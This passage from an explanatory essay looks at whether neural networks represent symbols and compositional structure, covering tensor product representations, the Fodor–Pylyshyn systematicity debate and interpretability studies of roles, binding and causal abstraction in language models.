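Infinitely many combinations of the four numbers satisfy this equation. Saba concludes that no neuron or collection of neurons can have a meaningful semantics.

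He calls the decomposition "undecidable", but in computer science that word describes a question that no program can answer correctly in every case. The difficulty here is just that one equation has four unknowns. Anyone with access to the network has more information than that. Training has already fixed the weights, and an engineer can record the inputs. Suppose that the weights are 0.6 and 0.9, and that the inputs on this occasion were 0.7 and 0.5:

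| What the engineer knows | What could have produced 0.87 |
|---|---|
| The output | Endless combinations of weights and inputs |
| The output and the weights | Endless pairs of inputs, such as (0.7, 0.5), (0.4, 0.7) and (1, 0.3) |
| The output, the weights and the inputs | Only 0.42 from the first input plus 0.45 from the second |
| The output, the weights, and a second neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ and has an output of 0.2 | Only the inputs 0.7 and 0.5 |

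The last row matters because it involves no record of the inputs. Two neurons together can preserve information that each loses on its own, so what is true of one neuron may not be true of a group.

Networks discard information. This neuron outputs 0 for every negative total, and nobody could reconstruct a photograph from the label "zebra". But someone who wants to explain why the network produced that label normally has the photograph, and can run it through the network again and look at every activation.

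Ordinary arithmetic also discards the numbers it combines. The number 7 might be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, but addition is still meaningful, and a shop can explain a bill because it keeps the receipt. In a later post, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Saba describes a robot that can explain why 3 × (5 + 2) is 21 because it has rules for adding and multiplying. The robot also needs the original expression. If it had only the 21, it could not tell whether someone had asked for 3 × (5 + 2) or 20 + 1. Saba is comparing a symbolic system that has kept its working with a network from which we have kept only one number.

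Saba could answer that a symbolic system stores the expression so that later steps can take it apart, whereas a network can't use an engineer's log. That would be a reasonable concern about how well networks reason, but it would not show that the engineer can't explain the networks.

The claim that composition in networks is irreversible also conflicts with the source that Saba cites for it. If a network can implement a Classical machine, as Fodor and Pylyshyn accept, then some networks compose reversibly. At most, the claim could hold for networks trained in the usual way, and testing that would require experiments.

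The engineer still does not know what x₁ and x₂ stand for. Knowing that they contributed 0.42 and 0.45 does not explain the output, just as printing the zebra network's 500,050 weights does not. This is Browne and Swift's problem of finding meanings, and running the network backwards would not solve it.

### Storing a sentence in a grid of numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with the tensor product representation, a general method for combining items in a network without losing them. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as "dog" and "cat", in roles, such as "subject" and "object". Each filler and role is a vector, or list of numbers.

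Suppose that dog is (1, 0) and cat is (0, 1). If a network simply added the two, "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog" would both come out as (1, 1). To keep them apart, the network has to record which noun fills which role. Let subject be (1, 1) and object be (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid:

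- dog ⊗ subject has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).
- cat ⊗ object has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1).
- Their sum, "dog chases cat", has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

To find the subject, we multiply each row by (0.5, 0.5), number by number, and add up the results. The first row gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the subject is (1, 0), which is dog. Using (0.5, −0.5) instead gives the object, (0, 1), which is cat. This step, called unbinding, works because (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 when multiplied by the subject vector and 0 when multiplied by the object vector, so whatever was bound to "object" cancels out.

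"Cat chases dog" gives a different grid, with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The same two multiplications now return cat as the subject and dog as the object.

In this example, the top row represents only the dog, which makes the grid easier to read than a distributed representation, but the method works for distributed representations too. If dog is (1, 1) and cat is (1, −1), "dog chases cat" has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every number in the grid combines contributions from both animals. The 0 in the top right is the sum of a 1 from "dog as subject" and a −1 from "cat as object". Like Saba's 0.87, that 0 by itself could have come from infinitely many pairs of numbers. Yet multiplying the whole grid by (0.5, 0.5) still returns (1, 1), which is dog, and multiplying it by (0.5, −0.5) still returns (1, −1), which is cat. The claim in Saba's later post that "the original components are lost"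 once a network has distributed the components of its input is therefore false for this grid.

However, nobody could unbind the grid without knowing the role vectors. Someone who found the numbers 2, 0, 0 and 2 inside a network would have no reason to connect them with dogs.

Tensor products also partly explain systematicity. A network that has vectors for dog, cat, subject and object has the vectors it needs to represent the dog as subject and the cat as object, or the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized an earlier proposal that treated "John as agent" and "John as patient" as separate features, no more related to each other than to "has a handle". A tensor product builds both from the same vector for John.

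Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we go back to the first pair of noun vectors but make object (2, 2), twice subject. "Dog chases cat" then has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Any vector that gives 1 with subject now gives 2 with object, so multiplying by (0.5, 0.5) returns (1, 2), the dog plus twice the cat. The multiplication no longer separates the two nouns, though someone who knew that each role holds exactly one noun could still work out who did the chasing. If subject and object were both (1, 1), the two sentences would produce the same grid of ones, and no method could tell them apart.

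Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so giving the verb its own role would take at least three numbers. Exact recovery needs a larger grid as structures grow, because the size of the grid is the length of the filler vectors times the length of the role vectors. Approximate recovery can use a smaller grid. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that unbinding can still be highly accurate when the roles are not independent.

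### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected Smolensky's solution. A Classical machine that writes "dog chases cat" also writes "dog", but a network that holds the grid with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) does not also hold the grid for "dog as subject". A mathematician can split the total into that grid and another one, but also in countless other ways. Only the activations that are present can cause anything, so on this view the parts of a tensor product have no effect on what the network does. They also objected that a theory of the mind has to explain why thought must be systematic, not just describe a network that happens to be. Smolensky later proposed that the vectors encode the same tree structures that Classical theories use, but Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity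 (Continued)*, argued that this still did not solve the problem.

In 1990, Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In the concatenative kind, the parts appear inside the whole, as words do in a written sentence. The functional kind requires only reliable general procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering them. For example, if dog is 2 and cat is 3, we could code "dog chases cat" as 2² × 3³ = 108 and "cat chases dog" as 2³ × 3² = 72. The exponent of 2 gives the subject and the exponent of 3 gives the object. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so we can always recover the parts, even though they don't appear inside the number as words do in a sentence.

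Functional compositionality is more or less what Saba calls invertible compositionality, and tensor products with independent roles have it. To keep his conclusion, he would have to adopt Fodor and McLaughlin's stricter standard and argue that we can explain a system only if its parts are physically present in the whole. That is hard to believe, since an accountant can explain a total even though it doesn't contain the prices that were added to get it.

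Also in 1990, David Chalmers addressed the question of causes with an experiment. He trained one network to encode sentences as distributed patterns, and a second to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive version. The second network never extracted the words, yet it also worked on sentences it had not been trained on. This is evidence that a process can depend on the structure of a sentence even when the words never appear separately. The experiment was small and used a tiny vocabulary. The network also learned from examples how to handle sentence structure, so the result does not meet the demand that the architecture guarantee systematicity.

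In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but thinks their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded in print that networks had explained systematicity without Classical machinery.

Describing a network in terms of fillers and roles can help explain it, whether or not philosophers count the fillers and roles as causes. Suppose someone subtracts "dog as subject" from a network's activations, adds "cat as subject", and finds that the network now answers as if the cat had done the chasing. The description would then be a good guide to what the network does. McCoy and colleagues have made edits of this kind in a language model, usually with the predicted effect.

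### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Smolensky showed how a network could store structure, but not how ordinary trained networks do it. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them.

The first experiments used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each network had to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 20. One half of the network, the encoder, turned the sequence into a vector of a few hundred numbers, and the other half, the decoder, produced the answer from that vector alone. All the networks got every test sequence right, including sequences they had not seen in training. This is a counterexample to the claim that composition in trained networks is irreversible, since the decoder recovers all six tokens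 after the encoder has mixed them together in one vector.

To find out how the vector stores the tokens, Zhang and McCoy froze each network and fitted a formula to its encoder:

h = W·(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + f₆ ⊗ r₆) + b

Here f₁ to f₆ are the vectors for the six tokens, and r₁ to r₆ are the vectors for their positions. The sum is a grid, which the program flattens into a list. The matrix W then stretches, rotates and compresses the list to the size of the network's own vector, and b is a constant. A training program adjusted all of these until h was as close as possible to the encoder's output.

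They checked the fit in two ways. Substitution accuracy is how often the decoder still gives the right answer when the formula's vector replaces the encoder's, and it averaged 99.97%. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the formula accounts for, and it averaged 0.94. For one network that reversed sequences, R² was only 0.83, but the decoder made no mistakes with the substituted vectors, so the variation that the formula missed was not necessary for correct answers.

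The networks' own vectors also fit the formula. If each token in each position adds a fixed amount to the total, then the vector for 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, should be close to the vector for 2 5 7. When Zhang and McCoy tested this with the six-token sequences, the nearest match was the right one 99.2% of the time.

Zhang and McCoy found that an approximate inverse can often recover the parts from a compressed vector. No linear method can recover every possible grid, because the grid in these experiments has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, while most of the networks' vectors have 256. But they suggest that the grids that actually occur may fill only a small part of the available space. The counts support this, since twenty tokens in six positions make only 120 pairs, and a vector of 256 numbers has room to keep 120 pairs distinct.

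However, the vector was sometimes much harder to read from outside the network than the decoder's performance would suggest. Zhang and McCoy trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict one token from the vector. For one type of network that reversed sequences, the probe for the first token was right only 59% of the time. The decoder got that token right every time, so the vector did contain the information, but the probe was too simple to extract it.

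#### Language models

Zhang and McCoy then turned to language models, using sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef." Five verbs and 77 occupations, which can each be subject or object, give 29,645 such sentences. They took the vector that the model's last layer produces at the full stop of each sentence, and fitted the formula to these vectors with subject, verb and object as the three roles.

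| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 |

R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn whole sentences into vectors for uses such as search. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models do worse because nobody trained their full-stop vectors to summarize a sentence.

All the sentences have the same form, so any difference between their vectors must come from the three words. In the formula, each word adds a fixed amount that depends only on the word and its role. Unless the fitting went wrong, the missing 26% to 36% is therefore the effect of particular combinations, such as anything special about a linguist seeing a chef. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, a word should contribute about the same thing to every sentence, and these vectors seem to meet that standard only in part. We also cannot tell from these figures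 whether the remainder affects what the model writes, because the 99.97% figure comes only from the small networks.

The formula could also fit well if a network stored "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" as two unrelated items, the arrangement Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to, because it could be fitted to each word-role pair separately. To test this, Zhang and McCoy withheld some pairs while fitting the formula, then tried it on sequences that contained them. For the small networks, the average substitution accuracy was 94%, though it fell to 82% for one network. For the embedding models, R² was 0.95 on sentences with withheld pairs and 0.97 on other sentences. The formula could hardly have predicted the withheld pairs unless the networks represented a word in one role much as they represent it in another.

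The test on the small networks is less demanding than it looks. McCoy and colleagues point out that if n pairs are unfamiliar, there are n! ways to put the leftover items into the leftover positions, so guessing has a 1 in n! chance of success and always succeeds when only one pair is unfamiliar. Zhang and McCoy required only one withheld pair per sequence, so many of the networks' successes might not depend on systematic binding. McCoy and colleagues tested several unfamiliar pairs at once, and in most cases performance was still clearly better than guessing.

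In all of these experiments, the networks themselves had been trained on the withheld pairs. The results concern how a network stores combinations it was trained on, and do not show that it could handle new ones.

Zhang and McCoy chose the fillers and roles by hand, which was easy because they had written the sentences. Nobody has a ready-made list of roles for an ordinary paragraph, let alone for everything a language model processes. Zhang and McCoy also kept the form of the sentences fixed, with the subject always the second word, so a good fit can't show whether a model represents "subject" or only "second word". When McCoy and colleagues used sentences of varying form, roles based on word order fitted the full-stop vectors considerably better than roles based on grammar.

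## Do trained networks develop symbols of their own, and how can one tell?

A formula with fillers and roles can fit a language model's activations even if the model doesn't use those roles. To find out what a network uses, researchers perform causal interventions, in which they change an activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Several studies since 2023 have used such interventions to look for variables in networks not designed to have them.

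### Telling a word from its role

The task in the main studies is to complete a pattern. A prompt gives two examples and an incomplete third, such as "cup lamp cup, fern coin fern, salt drum". The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "salt". In an ABB pattern, such as "lamp cup cup", the last word repeats the second. The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. Marcus and others used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

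When a network processes the second "cup" in "cup lamp cup", its activations might carry the word, the role (a repeat of the first word), or both. To separate these, researchers need two prompts in which the same word has different roles:

| Pattern | Prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup lamp cup, fern coin fern, salt drum | salt |
| ABB | lamp cup cup, coin fern fern, drum salt | salt |

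Both prompts have "cup" and "fern" as the third words of their examples, and both have the same answer. The researchers run the ABB prompt, record the activations at those third words, and paste them into the network while it processes the ABA prompt. If the activations carry only the words, the answer should stay the same, because the words are the same. If they carry the roles, the network should now treat "salt drum" as the start of an ABB pattern and answer "drum". Since "drum" isn't the right answer to either prompt, the network can't have copied it from the ABB run.

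A second pair of prompts tests whether an activation carries the missing word. Both follow the pattern ABA, but one ends with "salt drum" and the other with "drum salt". The missing word has the same role in both, so pasting an activation from the second prompt into the first changes the answer from "salt" to "drum" only if the activation carries the word, not just its role.

A language model gives every possible next word a score. The effect of a swap is the amount by which it raises the predicted word relative to the original answer:

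effect = (drum − salt, after the swap) − (drum − salt, before the swap)

For example, suppose "salt" scores 9 and "drum" 4 before the swap, and "salt" scores 5 and "drum" 8 after it. The score for "drum" minus the score for "salt" rises from −5 to 3, so the effect is 3 − (−5) = 8.

### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues ran these experiments on Llama3-70B, an open language model with about 70 billion weights (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). Given two examples, the model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

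Llama3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer has many attention heads, which move information between words. For each word, a head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the word's query with the keys of that word and all earlier words, then takes a weighted average of their values, giving the most weight to the words whose keys best match the query.

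The team found three kinds of head that together complete the pattern:

| Kind of head | Location | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early layers, at the third word of each example | The three words of the example | The role of the third word, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | The roles of the third words in the examples | The role of the missing word |
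| Retrieval | Later layers, at the end of the prompt | The predicted role | The word with that role in the incomplete example |

In the ABA prompt above, symbol abstraction heads match the second "cup" with the first word of its example and pass on the role A. Symbolic induction heads detect that both examples ended with A and predict another A. Retrieval heads then fetch "salt", the word in position A of "salt drum". Ordinary programs similarly use a variable's name to fetch the value stored under it.

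Swapping roles had its main effects at the positions and depths where the first two kinds of head were expected, and swapping words had its main effect later, where the retrieval heads were expected. Also as expected, at the third word of each example, symbol abstraction heads gave most weight to the first word in ABA prompts and to the second word in ABB prompts. Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts that combined words and roles in different ways. Outputs were similar mainly when the role was the same for the first two kinds of head, and mainly when the word was the same for retrieval heads.

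A swap can show that a component is able to change the answer even if the network doesn't need that component. The team therefore also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started instead with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all the heads to get the same drop.

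A head's score as a symbolic induction head had almost no correlation (r = 0.13) with its score as an ordinary induction head, an already known type that matches the current word with an earlier occurrence and predicts whatever followed it. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model copies text.

The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head kept traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. The causal experiments used only 20 randomly chosen prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the task has just two rules. The experiments are good evidence about how Llama3-70B succeeds at this task, but they don't show whether it uses similar machinery for harder reasoning.

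### What makes roles appear in training

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same patterns, with one example per prompt. Three heads in an early layer behaved like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama3, but the networks didn't develop the other two kinds. Instead, successive layers rotated the activations at the end of the prompt, in a way that depended on the rule, until the right word was in the position where the network reads its answer.

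Their main measure is the flip rate. They averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. For each new ABA prompt, they then changed the activation at that word in every layer:

new activation = old activation − ABA average + ABB average

For ABB prompts, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. The averages come from prompts with other words, so a high flip rate suggests that the network represents a role in much the same way regardless of which word fills it.

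Networks developed such roles when their training data were varied:

| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Number of words in the vocabulary | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words that always have the same role | Near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

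The result for 200 prompts is unsurprising, because those networks memorized their training prompts and failed on new ones. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 words completed new prompts correctly despite a flip rate of 5%, so they had apparently found a solution that did not use abstract roles. Their flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after they had mastered the task.

The network's size also affected the flip rate. When they first mastered the task with a vocabulary of 50 words, the standard network of 86 million weights had a flip rate of 0%, and a network of about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to solve the task using word statistics.

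In the experiments summarized in the last row of the table, some words appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. If every word is tied to one role, a network can learn which words are "A words" instead of the rule. The researchers then reversed the roles in the test prompts. Networks trained with 100 words failed this test when every word had been tied to a role, though they did well on ordinary test prompts. Networks trained with much larger vocabularies passed the reversed test whether or not the words had been tied to roles.

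The low flip rate in these experiments is harder to interpret than the failures because Li and Webb measured it on the reversed prompts. A network that fails on a reversed prompt may already be giving the other rule's answer, and if swapping the roles corrected that answer, the prompt would not count as a flip.

The researchers also removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, such as the separate vectors for queries, keys and values. Flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. Even plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads and are closer to the zebra network, had flip rates of 100% in all five runs. The perceptrons also failed on reversed roles under the same conditions as the transformers, though they needed about twice as many training steps to master the task. But a plain perceptron has no separate activations for each word, so the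 researchers had to add the difference between the averages to the whole hidden layer. The result therefore doesn't show where the network stores the role or how it uses it.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, searched the weights for separate parts instead. In one task, networks had to find the odd one out among four pictures, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. They searched each trained network for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" but not "touching". They then removed those weights to see whether the rest of the network could still detect "touching". Many networks had such separable parts, although most did not divide the task perfectly.

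### Keeping track of who lives where

ABA patterns need only two roles, but ordinary text requires a reader to keep track of which things belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told language models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model marks the members of each pair with a shared tag, which they call a binding identifier:

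- activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + first person tag
- activation at "France" = vector for France + first country tag
- activation at "Bob" = vector for Bob + second person tag
- activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + second country tag

The person tag and the country tag for a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them. Each word has its own activation, so the sums stay separate. If the model added everything into one vector, the sum would not show who lives where, which is the problem tensor products solve.

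To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second country tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand" to swap the two countries' tags. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

| Change to a 30-billion-weight LLaMA model | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
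|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries exchange tags | 0% | 3% |
| People exchange tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchange tags | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the best evidence, because the two exchanges cancelled out. If each had only damaged the model, doing both should have damaged it more. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. In texts about three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original tags with tags from other texts. Accuracy was 71% with tags from a text about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from short biographies, compared with 33% for guessing. The tags worked more reliably in larger models, but one question-answering task relied on a different binding mechanism.

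The later paper *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) complicates this account. It reports that language models retrieve paired items by combining position with two other mechanisms that give sharper signals. Position is a good guide near the beginning or end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. This pattern held across nine models and ten tasks.

The values in these experiments are ordinary words, but a variable in a program can also refer to another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs with lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b". To find the value of c, the network has to follow the chain back to 7 and ignore other chains in the same program. The chains had up to four steps. Early in training, the network predicted numbers at random. It then relied on a shortcut that favoured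 assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains systematically.

### Are these symbols?

The roles and tags meet some of Harnad's criteria for a symbol system. They have the same function whatever word they accompany, which makes them fairly arbitrary tokens. Symbol abstraction heads respond to whether two words match, not to what the words mean. The network can also recombine the tokens, as when "France" takes the tag that used to belong to "Thailand".

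They fall short in other ways. Two marks on paper are either the same letter or different letters, but Feng and Steinhardt found a continuous range of working tags, and the model confused tags that were too close together. The procedure for completing an ABA pattern is in the network's weights, not in a string of tokens, so in this respect the network is like Harnad's thermostat. A chain of four variables is a modest example of a composite expression. The systematic interpretation covers what a network does on one task, whereas Harnad wanted one for the whole system.

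They come closer to the mechanisms Marcus asked for, ones that match operations over variables. For the ABA task, Llama3-70B also has something close to an explicit semantic model. The parts of that model stand for identifiable things, and researchers can state how they combine, though nobody wrote this down in advance. The claim that neural networks never have such a model is therefore too sweeping.

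Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that such a network merely implements a symbolic system. Yang and colleagues partly agree. They think their results support the old claim that abstract thought requires some form of symbol processing, but conflict with the claim that the machinery has to be innate.

This answer is a reasonable defence of a theory of the mind. But it doesn't help critics who say that networks are opaque and reason badly because they lack symbols, since giving it means conceding that some networks have them. The results also don't give Fodor and Pylyshyn the guarantee they wanted from an architecture, because whether Li and Webb's transformers developed abstract roles depended on their training data. Anyone who says "merely" also assumes that the symbolic description leaves out nothing important. If the traces of particular words in Llama3's roles affect its answers, a description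 in terms of pure A and B will not predict those effects.

### When a network implements a program

The claim that a network implements a symbolic system needs a definition of "implements". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base theirs on causal interventions. Their example is a test that psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A simple program for this has three steps:

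1. B₁ is true if the first two objects match.
2. B₂ is true if the last two objects match.
3. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are both true or both false.

Suppose that each object is a 0 or a 1, and that a network's first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = f(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = f(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = f(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = f(x₄ − x₃)

As before, f turns negative numbers into 0. If the first two objects match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. These two units together correspond to B₁, and the other two correspond to B₂. Writing d₁ for h₁ + h₂ and d₂ for h₃ + h₄, we can let the rest of the network compute

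y = f(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99·(d₁ + d₂))

If both pairs match, y is 0. If neither matches, the sum is −1.98, which f turns into 0. If only one pair matches, y is 0.01. So y is 0 for yes and positive for no.

When the network receives the objects 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so y is 0.01 and the answer is no. If we replace h₃ and h₄ with their values from a run in which the last two objects matched, both become 0, y falls to 0 and the answer changes to yes. The program's answer also changes from no to yes when we leave B₁ true and change B₂ from false to true.

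The network implements the program if the two agree in this way under every corresponding intervention. In symbols:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level program. L_i is the network after intervention i, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the program, and τ translates the network's states into the program's states. When this holds, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Agreement on ordinary inputs isn't enough, because a network that had memorized the answers to all 16 inputs would give the same outputs as the program but might contain nothing we could change to get the effect of changing B₂.

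Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In an earlier study that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ with separate groups of neurons in a network trained on this task. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing it with new axes that each mix several neurons. They chose the rotation using distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until swapping values along the new axes has the effects predicted from the program. The score is the share of swaps on new examples that have those effects.

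### Why almost any network can match almost any program

A rotation is a simple translation, but the definition also allows more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the definition becomes trivial if translations can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak conditions, any network that solves a task then counts as implementing any program for that task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

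Roughly, the translation can then recover the original inputs from the activations, compute what the program would output after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that output. The match would reflect the translation's own computation rather than how the network normally works.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and a language model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The proposed program first determines the order in which the names appear. The researchers trained neural networks as flexible translations between this program and models from the Pythia family. They got a perfect match even for untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these models because it assumes that the network solves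 the task.

The results were similar for the task about pairs. Rotations gave a much poorer match in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that B₁ and B₂ had become harder to separate there. But with flexible translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear translations, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. In the task with names, a linear translation matched the Pythia model well only once the model had learned the task, as it should. But this remedy assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. A small recurrent network, for example, stored an item's position in the magnitude of its vector, and no linear translation can separate out such information. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a strict limit might miss something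 the network uses, whereas a loose one finds programs that are not there.

Another remedy is to test the translation on new material. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on one set of names, and it failed on another. Geiger and colleagues rely most on tests of this kind. They accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementation, but hold that a program explains behaviour only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces using the program above, we should expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows too. They cite work in which locating variables inside language models helped predict how the models would handle variations on a task.

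#### Linear translations can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that linear translations can produce false matches too. They start with a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A language model has one direction in its activations that separates "man" from "woman", and another that pushes the next verb towards the singular or the plural. Normally, the two directions are unrelated. But a linear translation can join them, so that copying its "gender" value from a sentence about a woman pushes the verb towards the plural. The model then appears to contain the rule. The researchers call such a false variable a parasite feature, and found this one in a model from the Pythia family.

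This example is harmless because nobody would believe it. The researchers' second example is a variable that people might well expect to find, the "carry the one" step in addition. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, the correct answer is 91, with a 1 carried from the units. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carrying. Copying the supposed carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81, and the researchers found a translation that often produced such changes. However, removing the part of the activations that contained this variable lowered accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Changing that part can change the answer, but the model's addition hardly seems to depend on it. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

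Both examples used translations slightly more flexible than a rotation, and rotations alone were less effective. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions. Even when a match is genuine, exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each of the program's variables is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

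These objections apply less to the evidence for roles in Llama3-70B than to the evidence for the carry variable. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of whole heads without training a translation to produce the answers they expected. When they removed the heads, the model also lost the ability to do the task. Feng and Steinhardt likewise obtained their tags by averaging rather than by training, and the tags worked in texts other than the ones they came from.

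## Do neural networks still fail at abstract reasoning, and would missing symbols explain it?

The best neural networks no longer generally fail at abstract reasoning. By late 2026 they were solving famous open problems in mathematics and nearly all the puzzles researchers had designed to expose their limits, though they still got some questions wrong that most people find easy. Networks did much worse in 2018, and the critics' explanation, that they lacked symbols, fitted the evidence better then than it does now.

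### "Jump twice"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks for systematicity in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), using a small artificial language called SCAN. The network reads a command, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", and must write out the actions, in this case "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". A few fixed rules translate all 20,910 commands, so anyone who knows the rules and the words can carry out any command.

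Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended heavily on which commands they held back:

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those combining "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Those requiring more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Those combining "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

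In the last test, the networks had learned "jump" on its own and practised commands such as "run twice" and "walk twice", but they could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier, probably because many other commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left. The networks resembled Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book learner, who knows many sentences but not how to rearrange them. A rule with a variable, "do x twice", would have succeeded where they failed, so SCAN was good evidence for the claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols.

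### Practice at learning new words

Five years later, the same two researchers got much better results by switching the training to meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). Each problem, or episode, had its own invented language. For example, "dax" might stand for a red circle, and "fep" might double whatever comes before it, so that "dax fep" means two red circles. The network saw some worked examples and had to translate new phrases. The words changed meaning from one episode to the next, so memorizing them didn't help.

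The network was a standard transformer with no symbolic component. On a task of this kind, 25 people gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time and made similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni also used meta-learning on SCAN. Accuracy was at least 99.78% on three tests of systematicity, including the one with "jump", but the network got all the longer commands wrong.

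So the failure with "jump twice" came at least partly from the training. Training also mattered for Li and Webb's transformers, which failed when the roles of words were reversed only when they had been trained on small vocabularies. The new training did not fix the failure with longer commands, which a symbolic program with the right rules would have avoided.

### Changing the names and numbers

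Large language models did well on school mathematics, but their training text might have contained very similar problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

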